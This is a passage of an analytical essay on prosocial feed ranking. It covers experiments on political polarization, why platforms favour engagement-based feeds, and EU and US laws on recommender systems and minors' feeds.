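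The findings of Piccardi and colleagues don't have to conflict with this earlier work, because the experiments changed different things. Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* does describe them as contradictory. But moving to a chronological feed removes hostility only as a side effect. Judging by the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, it would cut the share of political posts in which readers see anger by only about a sixth, whereas the extension on X removed nine tenths of the posts it targeted. This explanation fits Gauthier and colleagues' experiment with the chronological feed on X, which changed some political opinions but, as We Demain reports, had no significant effect on hostility towards the other party.

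Showing fewer like-minded sources is also imprecise, because a like-minded source may post a recipe and a source from the other side may post an insult. Piccardi and colleagues point out that of the earlier field experiments that exposed people to more of the other side, one lowered polarization and another raised it. In the one that lowered it, the economist Ro'ee Levy asked people to subscribe to news outlets that disagreed with them, and found an effect of about 0.03 SD. *Add News* did something similar automatically and had an effect of 0.044 SD. Reading a reporter from the other side may do less harm than reading its angriest politicians.

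Differences between platforms may matter too, since X carries more political argument than a Facebook feed made up mostly of relatives' posts. An effect of 0.03 SD is also so small that even a well-designed study can miss it. The most cautious reading of all these experiments is that broad changes to ranking have little effect on polarization, that targeted removal of hostile content has somewhat more, and that even this effect is small compared with everything else that makes people dislike the other party.

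### When the goal and the user disagree

*Add News* lowered polarization but made people's reported experience worse, so the two meanings of "prosocial" conflicted in feeds that people used. The conflict is especially clear in *Challenging Stereotypes*, which asked people for their opinions on nine issues and, to serve its designers' goal, used the answers partly to find posts they would disagree with from sources they liked.

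Participants whose feeds used *Challenging Stereotypes* spent more time on X and clicked, liked and shared more. A company looking only at X's usage data would conclude that they preferred the new feed, but their survey answers suggest that they liked it less.

The survey answers also need interpreting, because someone who reads about a war may truthfully report seeing something that affected them negatively and still be glad to have read it. The index combines such distress with whether people learned anything useful or made a connection, so it is a poor measure of endorsement. The researchers did not ask participants whether they would keep their new feed. They guess that unpleasant news, uncomfortable ideas and the loss of posts people valued may all have contributed to the decline. The decline was larger among Democrats (0.050 SD) than among other participants (0.015 SD).

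The conflict can be avoided. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* reduced polarization with no detectable loss in experience, and it only reordered posts that the platform had already selected for the user. *Add News* inserted strangers' posts, and *Challenging Stereotypes* also removed some of the user's own. It may be easier to make a feed less hostile than to improve it by adding posts that users didn't ask for. But *Diverse Approval* also replaced posts and did not make experience detectably worse, so inserting posts can't fully explain the conflict.

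The organisers decided not to ask users what they wanted. They said they liked the idea of greater user control, but most people don't use controls, so they also wanted to find good defaults. A simpler experiment was also easier to run. Companies ran the live tests that come closest to following stated preferences, such as Meta's use of predicted survey answers to rank Reels. They reported ratings, complaints and platform use, but not feelings between political groups. Milli and colleagues estimated these feelings for a timeline ranked by users' answers, but only in a simulation.

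A live experiment could compare the two goals by assigning people to one of four feeds: the platform's own, one ranked by predictions of what each user will later endorse, one that moves hostile posts down, and one that does both. The researchers could measure polarization, ask everyone a week later which posts had been worth seeing, and ask at the end whether they wanted to keep the feed. If users endorsed posts in the combined feed as much as those in the feed ranked for endorsement alone, platforms could reduce hostility without overriding what users want.

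### Who may decide what a feed is for?

These experiments also show why people might object to such feeds. The extension that made people warmer towards the other party could make them colder if its settings were changed, and three quarters of participants did not notice that it had affected their experience. A platform with a hundred million users could shift its users' feelings in the same way just before an election.

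The usual defence of such reranking is that a feed always favours some values. Michelle Lam, who helped lead the study with the mock feed, told Stanford HAI that social media already embeds values, but that companies often leave them implicit. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks engagement-based ranking is neutral, but it does not show that researchers are entitled to choose the replacement. A company that needs to justify giving replies more weight than likes also needs to justify giving compassion more weight than anger.

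A better argument starts from harm to others. My neighbour has an interest in whether my feed leads me to despise him, but he has no say in my settings. People accept limits on noise and pollution for similar reasons. But this argument depends on how much harm the feed does, and the evidence on that is weak. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that scholars disagree about whether affective polarization leads people to support violence or abandon democratic rules. Their experiment reduced polarization but did not detectably change support for partisan violence. The case for overriding what a user wants would be much stronger if a reranked feed prevented threats than if it shifted ratings on a feeling thermometer by 1.5 points.

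The choice of target is also political, even when both parties' supporters respond to it in the same way. Suppose a party's leaders plan to ignore an election result. A post that attacks the party and urges voters to reject any deal with it, distrust its supporters and avoid its rallies could show partisan animosity, opposition to bipartisanship, social distrust and social distance. Those are four of the eight attitudes, enough for Piccardi and colleagues' extension to rank the post lower. The score doesn't measure whether the warning is justified. Stray and colleagues say their aim is to make conflict constructive, not to eliminate it, but a classifier that penalises moral outrage will sometimes penalise posts by people who have good reason to be outraged.

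One response is to let users decide. Michael Bernstein, the senior author of the study on X, says the method gives researchers and end users power over ranking (Zaske, 2026, *Social Media Research Tool Lowers the Political Temperature*). Letting them choose respects people's wishes, but those who would choose a calmer feed are probably not the ones whose hostility worries their neighbours. Since few people change their settings, whoever picks the default will still decide for most users.

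A platform could instead ask users to approve the default feed. It could let random samples of Republicans and Democrats try several feeds for a month, tell them exactly what each one promotes and demotes, and adopt only a feed that most people in both groups would accept as the default. This would extend bridging from posts to the algorithm itself. It would not protect a minority that both parties dislike, and the company would still choose which feeds to offer. But it would give users a say in the default, which neither the contest's judges nor the engineers who set today's weights have done.

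## Will platforms rank this way, and can law require it?

Platforms rank by predicted engagement largely because people use such feeds more. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a semi-chronological feed for three months. Time spent fell by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, according to evidence collected by Cunningham and colleagues. In a 2018 Facebook test, time spent had fallen by only 3% after ten days, but it was still dropping when the test ended. Twitter kept some users on a chronological timeline from 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

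Predicted engagement may not explain the whole difference, because the standard feeds in these tests also used quality scores and other terms. The tests also did not include a feed ranked by what users say they want. But a company that sells advertising makes money from the time its users spend, and losses of this size make it wary of changing its ranking criteria.

### Why short tests favour engagement

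Some changes reduce the attention a platform gets at first but increase it later. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos that it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group of users who had not received the change.

Facebook saw the same pattern in reverse when it gave a random group of users a ranking function with fewer quality terms. Removing the terms against clickbait and "ad farms" had the biggest effect. After one month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts and were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than other users.

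As an invented example, suppose that demoting tabloid videos makes each remaining user watch 0.5% less but raises the share of users who stay each month from 98.0% to 98.3%.

| Time since the change | Watch time per remaining user | Number of remaining users | Total watch time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | −0.5% | +0.15% | **−0.35%** |
| 3 months | −0.5% | +0.9% | **+0.4%** |
| 12 months | −0.5% | +3.7% | **+3.2%** |

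The downside appears immediately, but the benefit builds over months. After two weeks, the gain in users is so small that chance variation could easily hide it. Platforms usually decide whether to release a feature after a one- or two-week test, so they would probably reject this one without running the longer test that could show its benefit.

Even a long test on a small share of viewers misses how creators would respond if the change applied to everyone.

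These results are old, and the feeds have changed a great deal since. YouTube's figures appeared in a 2017 book, and Facebook's come from a 2019 internal document and a 2023 book. Two cases are also too few to show how often such reversals happen, and both concern clickbait and similar material, which few people would defend. There is less public evidence that survey-based ranking raises retention, and the reported gains are tiny.

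Longer tests would help with changes that users like and that eventually bring them back, but not for someone who wants to spend half as much time on an app, because the company would lose that time however long the test ran.

### Changing the company, the payment or the ranker

Companies sometimes change their ranking on their own. In 2012, YouTube switched from maximising clicks to a mix of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. Companies also give weight to quality for reasons besides retention, such as their own ethical views or pressure from advertisers, regulators, app stores and the press. All of these reasons can weaken when a competitor is growing faster.

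Paid subscriptions would loosen the link between time spent on a platform and revenue, since a subscriber pays the same for ten hours a month as for forty. The company would still want people to keep subscribing, and people can keep paying out of habit. In the community model of Weyl and colleagues, organisations would pay too.

A further obstacle is that the users most likely to pay are often worth the most to advertisers. Suppose nine light users each bring in $3 a month from advertisements and one heavy user brings in $33, an average of $6. If the company sells an ad-free feed for $6, the heavy user has the most advertisements to escape and may well be the only one to buy it. The company then loses $27 a month. It could charge $33 instead, but hardly anyone else would pay that. (These figures are invented.)

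Another route is middleware, software from an outside provider that ranks a platform's posts for users who choose it. A browser extension can do this without the platform's help, as the one in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did. But it mostly works with posts the platform has already selected, and it does not work in phone apps. It may also break when the site changes its code.

Platforms can also resist add-ons. Forethought expects them to, because add-ons would, at least for a time, draw attention away from the posts that earn the most from advertising. In 2021, Facebook banned the developer Louis Barclay, whose extension Unfollow Everything helped people empty their News Feeds.

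Bluesky avoids this conflict by inviting outsiders to build feeds. An outside service sends the app a list of posts, and the app fetches and displays them. Because posts on Bluesky are public, the service can select from the whole network. It has access to likes and reposts, but not to how long a person looked at a post, so it has less behaviour to learn from than a platform's own ranking models. Users also have to be willing to move to a smaller network, or at least use it alongside the one where their friends are.

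On a closed platform, a ranker with full access would need to read posts that a user's friends shared only with their own friends. The user can consent to this, but the friends have not.

Somebody also has to pay for outside ranking. If a language model reads 300 posts a day for one user, at 500 tokens (word fragments) per post, it processes 4.5 million tokens a month. At a hypothetical price of $0.20 per million tokens, that costs 90 cents a month per user, or $10.8 million a year for a million users. A quality score is much cheaper because the service can calculate it once and use it for everyone, while a prediction of what someone would endorse has to be made separately for each person.

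Forethought argues that the basic advantage of new feeds is that users should prefer them, at least on reflection. If enough people switched, the large platforms would have a reason to rank the same way. But people also open apps when they are not reflecting, and a new feed has to appeal to them then too.

### The Better Feeds proposals

Many attempts at regulation have restricted personalised ranking or promoted chronological feeds as the alternative. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) argues that these are not the only options. Chronological feeds reward spam-like behaviour, since an account that posts forty times a day gets forty places. They also cannot work on a platform where users do not follow anyone. The 2020 tests support this criticism. The chronological feed raised the share of views going to untrustworthy content by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, partly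 because the standard feeds had been demoting such content.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute convened the sixteen authors, several of whom also worked on the workshop paper or the proposals described earlier. The report gives the group's consensus, though not every member agrees with every part. Its core rules are designed with American law in mind, and it includes further rules for other countries.

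| | Core rules | Further rules outside the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Input data and weights, measures of long-term value to users, and the measures by which companies judge their ranking teams | Samples of the most widely spread, most engaging and typical public posts, and measurements of harm to at-risk groups |
| Choice | An easy choice of recommenders, including one that serves long-term value, and preferences that the platform must honour | |
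| Defaults | For minors, a feed that serves long-term value, or a non-personalised one if the platform knows too little | For all users, a feed that serves long-term value |
| Testing | Continuous holdout experiments of at least twelve months, with published results and independent audits | |

The testing rule addresses the problem with short experiments. A twelve-month holdout would have detected YouTube's reversal, but it might have missed Facebook's, because the public evidence shows only that activity fell sometime between the first month and the end of the second year.

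The rule on disclosing team measures could be just as useful, because it would let outsiders see when a company says it values considered satisfaction but rewards its engineers for sessions per user.

The duty to honour preferences comes closest to requiring a feed that follows stated preferences, but it is easier to enforce when a user blocks a topic than when they ask for less of it. If a blocked topic still appears, the platform has clearly failed, but a platform that cuts football from ten posts a day to nine has technically complied with a request for less.

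### What European law already requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act is the main law in force on feeds. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. If a platform offers several options, users must be able to choose between them and change their choice at any time from the part of the app where the ranking appears. Article 38 requires the largest services, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option that is not based on profiling for each recommender system.

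EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person, including to predict their preferences or interests. A preference model does this, so a feed built on one could not serve as the option that Article 38 requires, although a platform could offer it as an additional choice. A chronological feed would qualify, and a feed ranked by a quality score that is the same for everyone might too.

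A Dutch case shows how details of the interface can undermine users' choice of feed. In September 2025, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, partly because Facebook and Instagram switched users back to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app or moved between its sections. The Amsterdam District Court ruled for the group on October 2 (Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*). It found that having to choose repeatedly causes "choice fatigue" and infringes users' autonomy, and ordered Meta to remember users' choice of feed and make the option easy to find.

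Meta had told the court that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. It made them in about three, by January 6, 2026, although about 4% of users still had the old interface in mid-March. By the time of the appeal hearing, Meta was contesting only procedural points, such as whether the case was urgent. The appeal court upheld the order on March 10 and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. In May, Bits of Freedom reported that Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. The order covers only users in the Netherlands.

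Meta says that such questions are for the European Commission and other regulators, not national courts. Fabbri finds the argument legally unsound, but notes that, as of July 2026, the Commission had not officially interpreted Article 27(3), the rule on switching. The Good Lobby, a campaign group, complains that Article 38 has been left effectively dormant. In March 2026, EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, filed a complaint alleging that YouTube makes its option without profiling counter-intuitive and hard to reach.

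The Commission has been more active on addictive design. SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding against TikTok, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and a highly personalised recommender system. The law firm Matheson says the Commission suggested screen-time breaks and changes to the recommender system. The Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta in July. If it confirms these findings, it could push both companies to change how they rank posts for everyone, not just for people who find a setting. Both companies can still contest the findings, and the suggestion to change the recommender system does not specify what the new one should reward.

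### The European proposals of 2026

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on November 11, 2026, according to its announcement, *Making your online experience fairer* (2026). It would replace a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to agree on a text. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover, and the rules would apply twelve months after entering into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

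Article 17(1) would let adults switch off four kinds of feature, which The Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) lists:

- autoplay, or continuous viewing without regular interruptions
- notifications unconnected to the user's own activity
- rewards for using a service at set times or more often
- features that simulate personal relationships

The list does not include engagement-based ranking. In terms of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the proposal addresses some of what makes a feed moreish, but not how the platform chooses posts.

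The Commission had considered going further. One option in early 2025 was to let users opt out of algorithm-driven recommendations, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Article 38 already provides something similar for the largest platforms. The Legal 500 also reports that the off switch would not apply to companies covered by the EU KIDS Act, a separate proposal on minors. Since that proposal covers social media, its final wording will affect how far the off switch applies to ordinary feeds.

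The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act on September 17, 2026. According to the Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, it would stop children under 15 from independently opening accounts on certain social networks and video platforms. Services open to minors would also need protective default settings, limits on addictive design and safeguards for recommender systems based on profiling, according to the National Law Review's *EU KIDS Act*.

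In October 2025, the European Parliament's consumer protection committee backed a more direct rule, a ban on engagement-based algorithms for minors, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU lawmakers propose social media ban for under-16s*. That November, the full Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution on protecting minors by 483 votes to 92.

### Minors' feeds and free speech in the United States

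American states have concentrated on young users. Legislators in 35 states introduced more than 75 bills on social media algorithms in 2023 and 2024, by Moehring and colleagues' count. More than a dozen became law, and many of those faced court challenges.

In 2024, New York passed the SAFE for Kids Act and California passed the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act. Both laws bar platforms from showing minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Broadly, they define an addictive feed as one that selects or ranks posts using information associated with the user or their device, with exceptions such as when the user has asked for posts by a particular author.

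These definitions apply whether or not the feed maximises engagement. If a platform ranked posts using a fifteen-year-old's survey answers, it would be using information associated with that user, so it would probably need a parent's consent too. The laws therefore restrict some prosocial feeds as well as the ones legislators were worried about.

The companies' main legal argument is that ranking is speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that limited how platforms moderate posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority said the First Amendment protects a platform when it selects and orders other people's posts according to its own standards. The majority left open whether it also protects a feed that responds only to how users behave.

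That exception creates an awkward choice for platforms. A company that says it merely gives people what they click on makes its ranking look less like speech. If it says its feed expresses a view about which posts are good, its legal position is stronger, but it has to take more responsibility for the result.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, also challenged California's law. In September 2025, a federal appeals court left the restrictions on feeds in place because NetChoice had not shown that they were unconstitutional in general. Whether a particular algorithm is expressive depends on how it works. The court did block a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default.

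The table compares these rules with the European ones.

| Rule | Status | Choice it requires | Design it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | In force | Easy switching, if the platform offers several options | None |
| Digital Services Act, Article 38 | In force | One option without profiling | None |
| Digital Services Act, duties on systemic risk | In force, with preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta | None | Possibly addictive features, including recommenders, case by case |
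| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 | Proposed | An off switch for four features | The same features, for minors |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed | Parental management of younger children's accounts | Addictive features for minors, with safeguards for profiling |
| California and New York laws | Passed in 2024 | Parental consent | Personalised feeds for minors without that consent |

As described here, none of these rules requires a platform to rank posts by users' stated preferences. Most let users opt out, usually to a less personalised feed.

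### Could a law require it?

One objection is that the standards are too vague. "Long-term value" could mean retention, satisfaction, well-being or later endorsement. A company could truthfully disclose that it measures long-term value by retention and leave its feed as it is. Bans have the same problem. Read literally, a ban on engagement-based algorithms might catch Meta's survey model, which uses predictions of engagement as inputs. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of that act, saying that parts of the text need clarification.

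Lawmakers could respond by specifying the measurement instead of the algorithm. A regulator could write one question, such as whether a post from last week was worth seeing. The platform would ask it of random users of the default feed and of an alternative, and publish both results. If 10,000 people in each group answer and about 60% say yes, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.4 percentage points. That is small enough to detect a large gap between the feeds, but a large sample doesn't correct for bias from people who ignore the survey. The company could also tune its feed to get better answers to that particular question, so the regulator would have to change the wording from time to time.

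Large technology companies, including Apple, Google and TikTok, make a different complaint. They argue in submissions that existing EU law already covers these harms (Goutbeek 2025, *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*). They are partly right, since the Commission is using the Digital Services Act against addictive design. But that law does not require companies to give weight to what their users say, so the complaint is a weak reason to reject a rule that would.

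The free speech objection is more serious, and its strength depends on which meaning of "prosocial" a law adopts. If a law required bridging, the government would be telling companies to promote posts that opposing groups approve of and, in effect, demote the rest. An American court would probably see that as interference with the company's own speech, and people elsewhere might reasonably object too. A law requiring a platform to honour a user's request for less football would leave the choice of content to the user. This should be easier to defend, but the company can still argue that the law forces it to publish a feed it would not have chosen.

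Disclosure rules are less intrusive, but they can still fail in court. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that made platforms report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. A list of ranking weights is more factual than such a report. *Better Feeds* proposes a default for all users only outside the United States, perhaps for such legal reasons.

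Finally, companies can comply without changing much for anyone. The Dutch case began over an option that kept switching itself off. Even when ranking controls work, few people use them. Domínguez de Olazábal of EDRi argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that the Digital Fairness Act leaves too much responsibility with users. In The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, objects to hiding an off switch in the settings of apps whose design undermines personal choice. Her Social Democratic group wants non-personalised recommendations to be the default.

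That would have an effect, but not necessarily the one users want. Judging by the tests in 2020, people would spend less time on the platforms, and a larger share of what they saw would be untrustworthy. They would also lose the survey predictions that now remove some of the videos they dislike. A default feed trained on later endorsements would fit users' wishes better, but a regulator would have to distinguish it from an ordinary engagement-based feed with a small survey term, which would require the weights and the results of long holdout experiments.

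The Commission is still gathering basic facts about how people interact with recommender systems. In August 2025, it invited bids for research on questions including how often they switch to a non-profiled feed or give explicit feedback. The Dutch order allows a comparison, because Meta now has to save users' choice of feed in the Netherlands but not in other EU countries. If many more Dutch users stay on the non-profiled feed, the old interface was holding them back, but if hardly any do, making the option easier to keep will not be enough.
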